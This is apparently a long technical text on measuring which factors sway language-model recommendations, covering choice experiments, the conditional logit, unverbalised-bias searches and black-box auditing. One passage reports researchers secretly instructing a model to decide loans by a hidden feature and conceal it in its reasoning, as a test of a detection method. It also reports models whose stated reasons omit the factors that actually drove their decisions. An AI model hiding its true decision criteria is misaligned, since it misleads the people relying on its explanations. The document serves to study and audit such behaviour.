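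Some trackers get large samples by combining answers to different requests. In his talk, Fishkin cites Gumshoe's calculation that ten prompts, each in seven phrasings and put to seven models, give 490 answers and a margin of error of about five percentage points. Running the whole set twenty times reduces the margin to one point. But the resulting rate is an average over seven models, and an operator whose product uses one of them needs the rate for that model.

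These formulas also assume that the runs are independent and that nothing else changes between the two sets. Fifty runs within ten minutes may all use the same search results, so they are weak evidence of what the model will recommend next week. If the seller tests the old page in May and the new one in June, a model update in between could cause the whole difference. If the seller controls what the model reads, alternating the two versions over the same days is safer.

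### When the answer never changes

An operator can avoid much of this variation by setting the temperature to 0, which helps when it has to reproduce a recommendation after a complaint. However, this setting also hides how close the decision was. Suppose the tokens that begin two advisers' names score 2.00 and 1.98. At a temperature of 1, the program picks them almost equally often, so the operator can see that the model barely distinguishes between them. At 0, it picks the first every time, apart from rounding effects, although a trivial change to the client's profile might reverse the order. The operator should therefore measure selection rates at the temperature its product uses, and try a higher one to see which decisions are close.

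Repeating a request can show that a model strongly prefers one option, but not why. If the model names the same adviser in 50 runs out of 50, the Wilson interval for her true selection rate starts at about 93 per cent. But she may have the closest match on assets, a biography that mentions business owners and the first place in the list. Each of these could explain the result, and none of them changes when the operator repeats the request.

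Repeating the earlier skincare test with the catalogue in its original order would never have shown that position mattered. To separate the possible causes, the operator has to vary the options' features, preferably at random, and count the picks again.

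## Measuring factors with randomised choices

In real records, the features that might explain a recommendation tend to be correlated. Advisers with long experience, for example, often also have more certifications and wealthier clients. Gillani and Baig (2026), in *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, point out the same problem in studies that ask chatbots to name real doctors. Such studies cannot separate the effect of a doctor's rating from the effect of her name.

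A choice experiment breaks these links by drawing each adviser's features at random. The firm invents the advisers, has the model choose among them many times, and works out from its choices how much each feature mattered.

### From a list of factors to a set of picks

The firm first lists the factors it suspects the model weighs and the values it will test for each, such as 5, 15 and 25 years of experience. It should include features that ought not to matter, such as the order in which advisers appear or the gender an adviser's name suggests, because the experiment can only measure the effects of features that the firm varies.

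For each trial, the firm then draws every feature of every adviser separately at random and shuffles the order of the list. Over many trials, advisers with 25 years of experience will have, on average, about the same certifications, client assets and list positions as those with five. If the model picks the more experienced advisers more often, their experience must be the cause, unless the difference is due to chance. The firm may have to exclude a few impossible combinations, such as five years of experience and a 20-year service award.

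The model sees each list with the product's usual system prompt and names one adviser. The firm records the pick and the features of every adviser on the list. It should also count the trials that produced no usable answer. Gillani and Baig excluded one reasoning model, deepseek-r1:7b, because it used its whole output allowance on reasoning before reaching an answer.

Every pick carries some information about every factor, so a single experiment can measure a dozen of them. It also measures each factor across many combinations of the others, whereas changing one field of one client's request shows the effect only for that request.

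### The conditional logit

The simplest analysis compares shares. If the model picks advisers with 25 years of experience in 12 per cent of their appearances and those with five years in 6 per cent, the average effect is six percentage points. Researchers often also fit a formula called the conditional logit, which estimates all the effects together and predicts the picks for new lists. It gives each option a score, known as its utility:

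U(i,j) = V(i,j) + ε(i,j)

V(i,j) = β₁x₁(i,j) + β₂x₂(i,j) + … + θ(j)

Here i is the trial and j is the option. Each x is a feature of the option, either a quantity such as its rating or a 1 or 0 for whether it has a badge. Each β is a coefficient, the amount by which the score U rises when that feature rises by one unit. θ(j) is the appeal that an option keeps from trial to trial, for example because of its brand or picture. Experiments with newly invented options in every trial leave this term out. The last term, ε(i,j), is random and represents sampling and anything else the formula omits. The model chooses the option with the highest U.

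If the random terms are independent draws from a particular distribution, the standard Gumbel, the probability that the model picks option j is:

P(i,j) = exp(V(i,j)) / Σ exp(V(i,k))

The sum runs over all the options k in the trial. *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026) links this form to work by Luce in 1959 and McFadden in 1974. A program finds the coefficients that make the observed picks most probable.

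A language model uses the same formula to turn token scores into probabilities, but the resemblance is only mathematical. The analyst chooses the features and fits the coefficients to the model's picks, and the model need not contain anything that corresponds to them. Wu and colleagues fitted the two-option version of the formula to flight recommendations.

### Eight products on a page

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built an imitation online shop called ACES to run such experiments. They took eight real Amazon listings in each of eight categories, including toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. A model saw a screenshot of the eight products in two rows of four and had to buy one that would suit a typical person. The researchers generated 500 random versions of the page per category, or 4,000 in total, for each of three models: Claude Sonnet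 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

On every page, the researchers shuffled the products and randomly changed their prices, ratings and review counts. They multiplied each price by a random factor that fell between 0.74 and 1.35 about two-thirds of the time, and varied the review counts more widely. A product originally rated 4.5 could receive any rating from 4.1 to 4.9. Between one and four products carried a "Sponsored" tag. Of the remaining products, one carried an "Overall Pick" badge, the shop's own endorsement, and another carried a notice that only a few were left.

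For Claude Sonnet 4, the coefficient of the Overall Pick badge was 1.060. To see what this means for a product that the model would otherwise pick with probability p, the analyst can use:

p′ = p·e^β / (1 − p + p·e^β)

With β = 1.060, e^β is about 2.886. The badge would therefore raise a product's selection rate from 10 per cent to 0.2886/1.1886, or 24.3 per cent. It would raise a rate of 50 per cent to 74 per cent, and a rate of 90 per cent to 96 per cent, so the gain in percentage points depends heavily on the starting rate.

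The badge's effect can also be expressed as a price increase. ACES uses the natural logarithm of price, whose coefficient for Claude Sonnet 4 was −1.623. If a product gains the badge and its price is multiplied by λ, its score stays the same when 1.060 − 1.623 × ln λ = 0. This gives λ = e^(1.060/1.623), or 1.92, so the badge offsets a price increase of about 92 per cent.

The table gives the resulting selection rate for a product that starts at 10 per cent and, in brackets, the price change that would exactly offset the effect.

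| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall Pick badge | 24.3% (+92%) | 19.9% (+65%) | 42.6% (+138%) |
| Top row instead of bottom row | 27.4% (+113%) | 24.0% (+91%) | 13.5% (+17%) |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% (+35%) | 20.3% (+67%) | 16.0% (+28%) |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% (+19%) | 15.6% (+37%) | 13.6% (+17%) |
| Sponsored tag | 8.9% (−8%) | 8.0% (−14%) | 7.9% (−11%) |

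All three models favoured cheap, well-rated and widely reviewed products, as a sensible shopper would. They differed in how much weight they gave these features and in which positions on the page they favoured. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, Claude the two middle columns, and Gemini the third and fourth. The top left was the best position only for GPT-4.1. Claude's coefficients imply that, if all eight products were identical, it would pick the one in the second column of the top row about 27 per cent of the time and the one at the bottom right 4.5 per cent of the time.

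The sponsored tag made a product slightly less likely to be selected than an untagged product in the same position. Real advertisers usually pay for a better position, so this result does not show that advertising hurts sellers.

The providers have since superseded all three models. Allouah and colleagues also found that model updates and rewritten listings shifted the picks.

### Coefficients outside the tested range

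The 92 per cent figure relies on a small share of the data. The experiment's random factors raised only about one price in 70 that far above its original level, and even fewer reached Gemini's 138 per cent. The formula assumes that the effect of price follows the same curve beyond the common values, and the data contain few cases that could test this. Extending the formula further gives absurd results. Claude's coefficients imply that one extra star would make up for a price 20 times higher, although no product rated 4.5 could gain a whole star in the experiment.

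Coefficients can also mispredict how a model responds to small changes in an unfamiliar setting. In a separate test, Allouah and colleagues showed the models eight listings, identical except that one had a rating 0.1 higher. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the higher-rated one about 71 per cent of the time, whereas the coefficients from the main experiment would have predicted about 18 per cent. When one of eight identical products was 10 per cent cheaper, Claude picked it every time, but the coefficients would have predicted roughly 14 per cent.

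The likely reason is that a small advantage decides the choice when the products are otherwise identical, but has little effect when they also differ in brand, reviews and badges. The main experiment measured the average effect on pages where products differed in these other ways. An operator whose catalogue contains many near-identical products, such as the same printer cartridge from twelve sellers, would badly underestimate the effect of price if it used coefficients estimated from a varied catalogue.

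### Telling a model to ignore position

The researchers repeated the experiment in September 2025 with two changed prompts. In one, they told the models to ignore a product's position and judge only its description, price, ratings, number of reviews and "perhaps tags". In the other, they added that the user was price sensitive.

The first instruction changed little. Claude's coefficient for the top row fell from 1.250 to 1.039. Allouah and colleagues describe this as no statistically significant change, although the fall appears small but real, given the standard errors they report. GPT-4.1's coefficient for the top row fell from 1.076 to 0.977. Claude's coefficient for the Overall Pick badge fell from 1.009 to 0.686, possibly because the word "perhaps" made tags seem less important.

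The sentence about price had a much larger effect. Claude's price coefficient went from −1.740 to −5.644 and GPT-4.1's from −1.586 to −9.243, while the badge no longer had a detectable effect on either model. Ratings and reviews also counted for less. Position still mattered, but little compared with price. For Claude, being in the top row offset a price about 105 per cent higher with the default prompt, but only about 11 per cent higher with the price-sensitive prompt.

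This suggests that an operator can weaken an unwanted factor more by telling the model what should count than by forbidding the factor. The evidence covers only one such criterion, price, which is unusually clear. Gemini's preference for the top row became a slight preference for the bottom row, which is no more justified.

Allouah and colleagues also tested whether the position effects came from reading screenshots, by giving the models the same products as a plain text list in JSON. Claude and GPT-4.1 now favoured the first product and Gemini the third. The Overall Pick badge had a stronger effect than before, raising a product's chance of being chosen from 10 per cent to 58 per cent with Claude, 56 per cent with GPT-4.1 and 73 per cent with Gemini. Telling the models to ignore position again left most of Claude's preference for the first product intact. GPT-4.1 no longer showed a clear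 preference for the first product when given the price-sensitive prompt.

So an operator cannot avoid these effects just by giving its model structured data, but it can shuffle the list for every request. The model may still favour the first product, but no seller benefits from this more than another in the long run.

### Comparing one model with another

The size of a model's coefficients depends partly on how consistent its choices are, so comparing coefficients directly can mislead an operator choosing between two models. The formula fixes the size of the random term ε, so a model with less randomness in its picks gets larger coefficients overall. If two models make the same trade-offs between price and rating but one follows them twice as consistently, that model's coefficients will all be twice as large. Dividing one of a model's coefficients by another removes this common scale.

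*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading the raw numbers can be. The researchers borrowed the design of an earlier survey of guests at a Hong Kong hotel. They described rooms by view, floor, access to the hotel's club, free minibar, guest smartphone, cancellation terms and price. They sorted all 480 possible rooms into 240 random pairs and told each model to choose one room from each pair for a user.

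From the fitted logit they calculated the model's implied willingness to pay for each feature, which is the rise in price that would cancel out the feature's appeal. Because they had first divided every feature by its standard deviation σ, they had to convert the ratio back into money:

willingness to pay = (β of the feature / β of price) × (σ of price / σ of the feature)

They report this as a positive amount for a feature that the model likes. For access to the club, the results were:

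| | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of club access | 1.94 | 3.72 | 9.94 |
| Coefficient of price | −1.17 | −3.12 | −13.25 |
| Implied willingness to pay | HK$1,874 | HK$1,349 | HK$849 |

Gemini has by far the largest coefficient for club access but the lowest implied willingness to pay for it. The club coefficient is large because Gemini's choices were more predictable, and its price coefficient is proportionally even larger. Compared with the guests in the original survey, who would have paid about HK$437 for club access, all three models overvalued the club and undervalued the view. Reusens and colleagues use the guests only as a point of reference, since a model's trade-offs can differ from theirs without being wrong.

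Part of the club's appeal came from its description, which mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. When the researchers cut these details, Llama's figure fell to HK$864. A longer description of the harbour view, which mentioned famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets, nearly doubled the view's value for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two models. The values measured for these features therefore partly reflected how they were described.

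Llama's HK$1,874 is also outside the tested range. Rooms cost between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200, so no two differed by more than HK$1,600. The figure means that club access usually outweighed any price difference in the test. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company was paying, Gemini's figure rose to HK$92,562, which shows only that price had almost no effect on its choices.

In some cases the method could not produce estimates. When the user was a student on a tight budget, Gemini always chose the cheaper room, so there were no trade-offs to measure. Several smaller models were also unsuitable, as some chose the first room whatever it offered. Even for the larger models, 240 choices left some estimates unstable. Swapping the order of the two rooms raised the estimated value GPT-4o placed on the view from HK$116 to HK$365.

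Price-equivalents have another weakness for comparing models. Dividing by the price coefficient removes differences in consistency, but the result still depends on how strongly price affects each model's choices. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured price-equivalents without a logit. They showed models two matched products, such as headphones with the same rating and specifications, and added one sentence to one product's description. They then raised that product's price in steps until the model chose it only half the time.

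The sentence "Recommended by audio experts" offset a price rise of 19.8 per cent for GPT-4o and 1.6 per cent for Claude Sonnet. Both models clearly preferred the recommended headphones at equal prices, and Buecheler and colleagues attribute Claude's small figure to its strong response to price. At the other extreme, Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing some products at more than double the price. When two identical products differed in price by 10 per cent, it chose the more expensive one 44 per cent of the time. Its price-equivalents were huge mostly because it barely responded to price.

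Even so, the price steps revealed differences that selection rates alone would not have shown. With GPT-4o, six kinds of sentence each won at least 95 per cent of the choices at equal prices, yet their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 per cent. A notice that few items were left was among the weakest, but an operator who tested only equally priced products would have thought it about as effective as a claim of 100,000 customers.

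### Averages that hide opposite effects

Gillani and Baig used the method to study how models recommend people. They had seven models choose among five invented family doctors and collected 40,068 usable responses. They randomised each doctor's patient rating, number of reviews, fee, years in practice and several other features, along with a name that suggested a gender and an ethnicity. The patient was either new in town, chronically ill, or uninsured and paying out of pocket.

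Their main measure, the average marginal component effect, is the change in selection rate when one feature changes, averaged over all the other features. With five doctors to choose from, the average selection rate is 20 per cent. Increasing a doctor's rating from 3.9 to 4.7 raised the rate by 31.4 percentage points, and increasing the fee from $90 to $190 lowered it by 20.0. Being listed last rather than first lowered it by 6.2 points. A name that suggested a woman rather than a man raised it by 2.5 points. Compared with White names, Hispanic and South Asian names raised it by nearly 3 points, and Black names by 1.3.

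The effects of names are small, but they go in the opposite direction to the discrimination that similar experiments have found among people. The evidence about particular groups is weaker than the evidence that names matter at all. The researchers used several names for each combination of gender and ethnicity, and the choice among them unexpectedly made a difference. A doctor's apparent ethnicity may therefore have mattered less than how familiar or appealing her particular name was to the model.

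The averages also conceal large differences between patients. Expressed as a fee, the higher rating was worth $157 per visit overall. It was worth about $366 for the patient who was new in town and $47 for the uninsured one, so the overall figure describes neither. (The first two figures again exceed the $100 range of fees that the researchers tested.)

Affiliation with a university hospital seemed not to matter on average, since the measured effect of 0.3 points could easily be chance. But it was worth $19 for the chronically ill patient and counted against the doctor by about $6 for the uninsured one. An auditor who saw only the average would have excluded hospital affiliation from the list of factors.

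Pooling several models can also hide large differences between them. An earlier study of hotels, *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026), tested 12 models and found that being listed first was worth about $12 a night on average, but at least ten times that for one model. However, a study may have too little data to report each model separately. Gillani and Baig considered 3,024 sets of doctors per model too few to measure the effects of names one model at a time.

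Six of the seven models in the doctor study were small and had published parameters, and the seventh was GPT-4o mini, so the study provides little evidence about the assistants most patients use. Gillani and Baig also tried four newer Claude models, including Sonnet 5 and Fable 5, on the first 50 sets. All four favoured high ratings and low fees. They also picked doctors with East Asian names 31 to 36 per cent of the time and those with White names 12 to 19 per cent, a difference that did not appear in the main study.

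The agreement among the four models adds less support than it seems to, because all of them saw the same 50 sets, which contained only about 50 doctors from each ethnic group. If the doctors with East Asian names happened to have better ratings or lower fees, every model would have picked them more often. The researchers rightly treat the result as a reason to run a proper test.

### Effects that depend on each other

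The basic logit adds up the effects of separate features, so a badge adds the same amount to a product's score whether the product is cheap or expensive. If the effect of one feature depends on another, the analyst has to add a term for their combination, called an interaction, such as β × rating × number of reviews. Without it, the estimated effect is an average that may not match any actual case.

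Some interactions are easy to foresee. Gillani and Baig found that a high rating helped a doctor more when it came from many reviews, as expected, since an average of 12 reviews is less reliable than an average of 400. Others depend on meaning. Buecheler and colleagues found that, for a coffee machine, a recommendation by audio experts was worth only 1.9 per cent of the price and one by relevant experts was worth 21.6 per cent, a difference that a single coefficient for "expert recommendation" would have hidden.

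The firm cannot test every combination. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and estimating an interaction takes more data than estimating the effect of a single factor. Some designs also make certain interactions impossible to measure. In ACES, the Overall Pick badge never appeared on a sponsored product, so the experiment could not measure whether the sponsored tag weakens the badge's effect.

Measuring effects in percentage points can also produce interactions that would be absent from a logit model. In the earlier example, the same badge, with the same coefficient, added 14 points to a product at 10 per cent and 24 points to one at 50 per cent. Gillani and Baig therefore also checked the interaction between ratings and reviews in a conditional logit, and found that it had the same direction.

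Buecheler and colleagues looked for interactions between three selling points (popularity, expert recommendation and scarcity) and found none. If there are none, an auditor could test each selling point alone and add up the results. But they used only one model and six pairs of products, and they acknowledge that they could have missed moderate interactions.

### When an option drops out

The conditional logit also makes the strong assumption that the ratio between the probabilities of two options depends only on those two. When one option is removed, even the model's favourite, the others therefore gain in proportion to their previous shares.

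Suppose a model recommends each of two advisers who specialise in business owners 40 per cent of the time, and a generalist 20 per cent. If the first specialist retires, the logit predicts that the second will receive 67 per cent of recommendations and the generalist 33. But if the model favours specialists and chooses between the two almost at random, the second will receive about 80 per cent and the generalist will stay at 20. A firm that used the logit to plan its advisers' workloads would send too few clients to the remaining specialist.

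The calculation of the badge's effect relies on the same assumption. When one product's share rises from 10 to 24.3 per cent, the formula cuts each competitor's share by about 16 per cent, even if the product competes with only one of them. ACES showed the same eight products on every page of a category, so the researchers never observed what happened when one was missing. An operator can test the assumption by leaving out options at random and comparing the new shares with the logit's predictions.

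A model's choices may not fit any fixed set of preferences, even allowing for random variation. *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (2026) notes that work on AI shopping agents often implicitly assumes that they do. It sets out a test in which a model chooses from many different menus drawn from 18 Apple Watches. The results would cast doubt on the assumption if, for example, the model picked a watch more often after another was added to the menu, because adding a watch cannot raise another's share if preferences stay fixed.

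### From the test page to the product

All these experiments gave the model a short, tidy list. In ACES, every product fitted on one screen and the model never had to search, scroll or open a product page. Buecheler and colleagues say that their two-product test measures susceptibility under clean conditions and does not predict behaviour in a live shop. A shopping agent that writes its own search terms may never see the product with the best rating, and a coefficient for ratings would not show this.

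Randomly combining attributes can also produce implausible products. In real shops, price, quality and popularity are related, and a very cheap product with excellent reviews may be a fake. If a model avoids such products because they look suspicious, the experiment will understate how much price affects its choices among ordinary listings. When models in ACES passed over the cheapest of several identical products, their explanations sometimes cited a probable pricing mistake.

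An operator can avoid some of these problems by running the experiment inside its own product. It can keep the real system prompt, document format and number of options, and draw prices and ratings from the range its customers see. It can then set aside some real requests and check whether the fitted coefficients predict the model's picks. If they predict poorly, the list of factors may be incomplete. A feature that the operator did not vary, such as the tone of an adviser's biography, has no coefficient of its own, even if the model responds to it strongly.

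## Finding factors the tests left out

An operator can vary more features in its choice experiment, but it will mostly add ones it already suspects matter. For example, a firm worried about discrimination will vary its advisers' names but may never vary how formally their biographies are written. Some researchers therefore use a second model to suggest factors and a program to test each one.

### A second model proposes the factors

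In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built an automated search of this kind. It looks for unverbalised factors, which change a model's decisions but are rarely among the reasons the model gives. The search needs only black-box access and a set of inputs, such as loan applications.

A program sorts the inputs into ten groups of similar texts and takes three from each. A language model, OpenAI's o3, receives these 30 inputs without the tested model's decisions and lists features that might affect a decision, such as the applicant's gender or the tone of the letter. For each feature, it writes one instruction for adding the feature to a text and another for removing it.

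Another model follows these instructions to write two versions of each application, one with the feature and one without. A separate model discards a feature if the two versions also differ in some other way.

The tested model then decides on both versions. Pairs that get the same decision twice are no evidence of an effect, so the search concentrates on pairs in which the decision flips. Some decisions flip by chance, because the researchers used a temperature of 0.7 and collected only one answer per version. However, chance should produce about as many flips in one direction as in the other. McNemar's test checks whether the two numbers differ by more than chance would explain. In its simplest form, it calculates:

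χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of pairs in which the model approves only the version with the feature, and c is the number in which it approves only the version without it. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs, b is 70 and c is 40. The feature then raises the approval rate by three percentage points, and χ² is 900/110, or 8.2. If the feature had no effect, an imbalance at least this large would occur in about 0.4% of such tests.

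That would be good evidence if the researchers had tested only one feature. But if they test 100 features that have no effect, about five will pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance. They therefore apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of features tested. With 100 features, the threshold becomes 0.05 per cent, and the example above no longer passes.

To save money, the search starts with about 200 pairs for each feature and adds more in stages. It stops early if the evidence is already overwhelming or the feature has almost no chance of passing. This cuts the number of requests by roughly a third.

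Finally, the search drops any feature that the tested model cites as a reason in more than 30 per cent of its answers, either to the original applications or in the flipped pairs. A passing mention does not count. GPT-5-mini judges whether an answer cites the feature as a reason, and it agreed with human readers on 84 of 100 sample answers.

### What the search found

Arcuschin and colleagues gave seven models three tasks: choosing job applicants to interview (1,336 inputs), approving loans (2,500) and admitting students to a university (1,500). The models included GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. The researchers reported 52 effects, ranging from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points and averaging 3.4. The table lists six.

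| Feature that raised the model's approval rate | Task | Model | Effect, in points | Share of answers in flipped pairs that cited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority rather than majority ethnicity | Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| Formal rather than casual tone | Loans | Gemma 3 27B | 4.4 | 2.4% |
| Female rather than male applicant | Admissions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.3 | 10.9% |
| Fluent Spanish | Hiring | QwQ-32B | 4.0 | 11.8% |
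| Minority rather than majority religion | Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 | 12.4% |
| Flawless rather than faulty English | Loans | Gemma 3 12B | 3.5 | 1.0% |

One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved one and rejected the other, without giving religion as a reason in either answer. Its explanation for the rejection was that the applicant's debt-to-income ratio was an insurmountable concern, while its explanation for the approval was that his creditworthiness outweighed that concern.

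This pair alone would prove little, since the model might have given two different answers to the same application if it had seen it twice. The evidence is the imbalance across 2,500 pairs, which chance would produce less than once in a million tries.

The search discovered less than the number 52 suggests, because that number counts separate wordings of the same feature. Gender alone appears in six wordings in the hiring task. Of the 52 effects, 46 concern gender, race, ethnicity or religion, which a careful auditor would have tested anyway. All 46 favoured women or minorities, as names did in Gillani and Baig's experiment with doctors. The other six, which concern fluent Spanish, good English and formal tone, are the new finds and the better argument for an automated search.

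The features that the search drops may matter more to an operator than those it reports. Living near the job raised a candidate's chance of an interview by 20 points, but it is not among the 52 because the model always cited it. Good English had an effect of 21.5 points in hiring, and the model cited it in 79 per cent of its answers. Both are still factors, so an operator that uses the method to find out what its product weighs should keep the dropped features and their measured effects.

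An operator would also have to adapt the search, because Arcuschin and colleagues tested it mainly on yes-or-no decisions. They suggest that for recommendations, a program could record some other measure of the answer. For example, the wealth-management firm could edit one adviser's biography and count how often the model picks her with each version.

### What the search can miss

The search tests only the features that o3 proposes. o3 reads just one or two per cent of the inputs and is instructed to consider what a biased or dishonest person might pick up on. That wording suits a search for discrimination, but it may not lead o3 to less suspicious features, such as the length of an adviser's biography. Results also vary between runs. In five runs of the loan task on one model, the search found an effect of gender every time and of English proficiency four times.

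Some edits change two things at once. In the researchers' published example of tone, the casual application asks for money for a nice vacation and some great times, while the formal one calls the vacation "much-needed" and says it will allow the applicant's family to recharge. A lender might care about the family's need for a rest and not about tone. The model that checks the edits removed 42 per cent of the proposed features but evidently kept this pair.

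Fluent Spanish raises a similar problem, because the model might be responding to the skill or to the ethnicity it suggests. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore also tested French, German and Mandarin. Spanish raised the interview rate by 3.5 to 5 points in the four models they tested. French and German had little effect, and Mandarin had a clear effect in only one model. This suggests that the models respond partly to ethnicity, but the evidence is weak. Each figure is based on 200 pairs, none would remain statistically significant after the correction for multiple tests, and the four models did not include QwQ-32B, the model in which the search had found the effect.

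The search can also miss small effects. With the usual number of pairs, an effect had to be at least four or five points for the search to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. In a side experiment on Gemma 3 12B, five features the search had not reported, including willingness to relocate and a professional email address, raised the interview rate by 0.9 to 3.1 points each time the researchers regenerated the edits. Several such features could together matter more than one the search reports.

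Arcuschin and colleagues describe their measured effects as lower bounds, because their strict tests filter out borderline cases. Strict tests can also make the reported effects too large, because a search that usually misses three-point effects will tend to detect the ones that chance has exaggerated.

The researchers also tested the search on effects they had planted by secretly instructing a model to approve or reject loans according to a particular feature and to hide this in its reasoning. The search found 34 of 40 such instructions. But the instructions told the model always to approve or always to reject, so the effects should have been far larger than three or four points. The researchers also chose features that the search had proposed in earlier runs, so the test could not show how often o3 overlooks a feature.

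### An audit with a known answer

Nobody knows every factor an ordinary model weighs, so there is no way to count how many an auditor missed. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, avoided this problem by planting flaws in the models to be audited. These were small statistical models that predict how stroke patients will fare, and the auditor was a language model, GPT-6 Astra.

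The researchers trained eight such models on 25 facts about each patient, such as age and blood pressure, using data from a large clinical trial. They made 24 copies and planted one flaw in each. Eight copies predicted too low a risk for a subgroup of patients. In another eight, the effect of a risk factor was reversed, so that drowsiness, for example, lowered the predicted risk. The remaining eight had a sudden step, such as a jump in predicted risk at a certain age. The subgroup and step flaws were large. They shifted the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by one unit, which is enough to lower a predicted risk from 50 per cent to 27 per cent.

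GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could give the models invented patients and read their predictions, but it could not see their internals and was not told that anyone had planted flaws. A program judged GPT-6 Astra's reports by rules the researchers set beforehand.

It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96 per cent. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the result amounts to 23 successes in 24 models, with a 95 per cent interval of 80 to 99 per cent. The flaw it missed was the smallest of the reversed risk factors.

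It also raised many false alarms. Of the 1,089 reported problems that the program could check, 60 per cent failed the check, though the researchers had expected at most 10 per cent. Most of the failed reports described real features of the model that were too small or too local to pass. But 15 per cent of the 1,089 reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. In 21 of 24 runs on models without a planted flaw, GPT-6 Astra still listed at least one problem.

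The order of the list helped only when the model had a planted flaw. That flaw came first in 68 of the 69 successful runs. On the clean models, the first item passed the check in only six of 24 runs, and in 11 runs it was not in the model. An auditor who did not know whether her model had a planted flaw could not tell from the list alone whether the first item was serious.

These conditions were also easier than those an operator faces. The prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for, and Liu and Yang acknowledge that the test does not show what the auditor would find without that hint. A script they wrote for this task found all 24 flaws. The stroke models had 25 named inputs and returned an exact number for every patient, whereas a recommendation depends on free text and is a single pick that may change on the next run. Still, the result supports having a language model propose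 factors and a separate test on the audited model confirm or reject each one.

### Two explanations that fit every test

GPT-6 Astra also wrote a formula to imitate each stroke model. Its formulas typically had 128 terms and matched the models' predictions with an average R² of 0.976, where 1 is a perfect match. An analyst's formulas, with 42 terms, reached 0.959. So two quite different descriptions of a model can fit it almost equally well, and the same can happen with explanations of why a model recommends one product over another.

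Suppose an operator tests a shopping assistant on headphones from its own catalogue, where better-rated headphones always have more reviews. Headphones with 4.2 stars have 300 reviews, and each additional 0.1 stars comes with 300 more, up to 4.6 stars and 1,500 reviews. The assistant always picks the pair with 4.6 stars. One analyst concludes that it picks by rating, and another that it picks by number of reviews. Both analysts would predict the same pick in every test on these products, so repeating the tests cannot show which of them is right.

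Then a new pair appears with 4.9 stars and 12 reviews. The assistant will now recommend the new pair if it goes by rating, but stay with the old one if it goes by the number of reviews.

The same ambiguity affects estimated weights. Let a be the number of points that the assistant's choices imply for each extra 0.1 star, and b the number for each extra 100 reviews. In the old catalogue, a step of 0.1 star always comes with 300 more reviews, so we can estimate only the total for one step, a + 3b. Suppose this total is 3. The table shows three sets of weights that fit the data equally well, and what each implies for the new headphones.

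| Points per 0.1 star (a) | Points per 100 reviews (b) | Total per step (a + 3b) | New pair's lead over the old favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | +9.0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 3 | −2.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | −14.9 |

A quantity is identifiable if enough data of the available kind would determine its value. In this example, a + 3b is identifiable, but a and b individually are not. A million more tests on the old catalogue would make the estimate of a + 3b extremely precise but leave a and b as uncertain as before.

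Randomising ratings and review counts separately, as in the experiments described earlier, solves this particular problem. But if the operator writes warmer biographies for its more experienced invented advisers, it cannot tell whether the model responds to the experience or the warmth.

A test can miss the effect of a combination of features even when it includes every feature. Twenty yes-or-no features form 1,048,576 different profiles, and testing each one 50 times would take more than 52 million requests. A choice experiment avoids this by testing a small sample and assuming that the effects mostly add up, which is usually sensible but can hide exceptions. Suppose a model rejects any adviser with a certain combination of ten features. If each feature is present half the time, one profile in 1,024 has the combination. There is a 38 per cent chance that the combination never appears in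 a test of 1,000 random profiles, in which case the results could not distinguish this model from one without the exception.

The statistician Breiman (2001) described the general problem and named it the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Suppose an analyst has 30 variables and wants the best formula that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five, and many will usually give predictions almost as good as the best. Breiman illustrated this with three formulas whose errors are within 1 per cent of each other. No variable appears in all three, and only one appears in two, so the variables that seem to matter depend on which formula the analyst picks. He also trained a small neural network on simple data 100 times, from different random starting points, and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same error.

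Rudin (2025) points out in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that an analyst with many equally good models cannot determine which one generated the data. Breiman's analyst had to work with the data available, but operators can run new tests. If two explanations of a shopping assistant's choices fit equally well, the operator can invent a product for which they predict different choices and see what the assistant picks, but only if someone has already thought of both explanations.

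### Why attribution scores do not settle it

Software for explaining models often produces attribution scores, which give each feature a number for its contribution to one particular decision. A score of +2 for experience and −1 for fees looks like the list of weights that the operator wanted. Two of the best-known methods are SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Both are complete, which means that the scores for one case add up to the difference between the model's output for that case and its output for a baseline, such as the average case:

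Σ φ(j) = f(x) − average of f(X)

Here φ(j) is the attribution score of feature j, f(x) is the output for the case being explained, and X is the baseline cases. Scores with this property do not reveal how the output would change if a feature changed. Suppose a model rates advisers only on experience, and gives 2 points for five years, 8 for 15 years, 7 for 25 years and 3 for 35 years. If the four kinds of adviser are equally common, the average rating is 5, so an adviser with 25 years gets an attribution score of +2 for her experience. The positive score suggests that experience helps her, but ten more years would lower her rating by four points and ten fewer would raise it by one.

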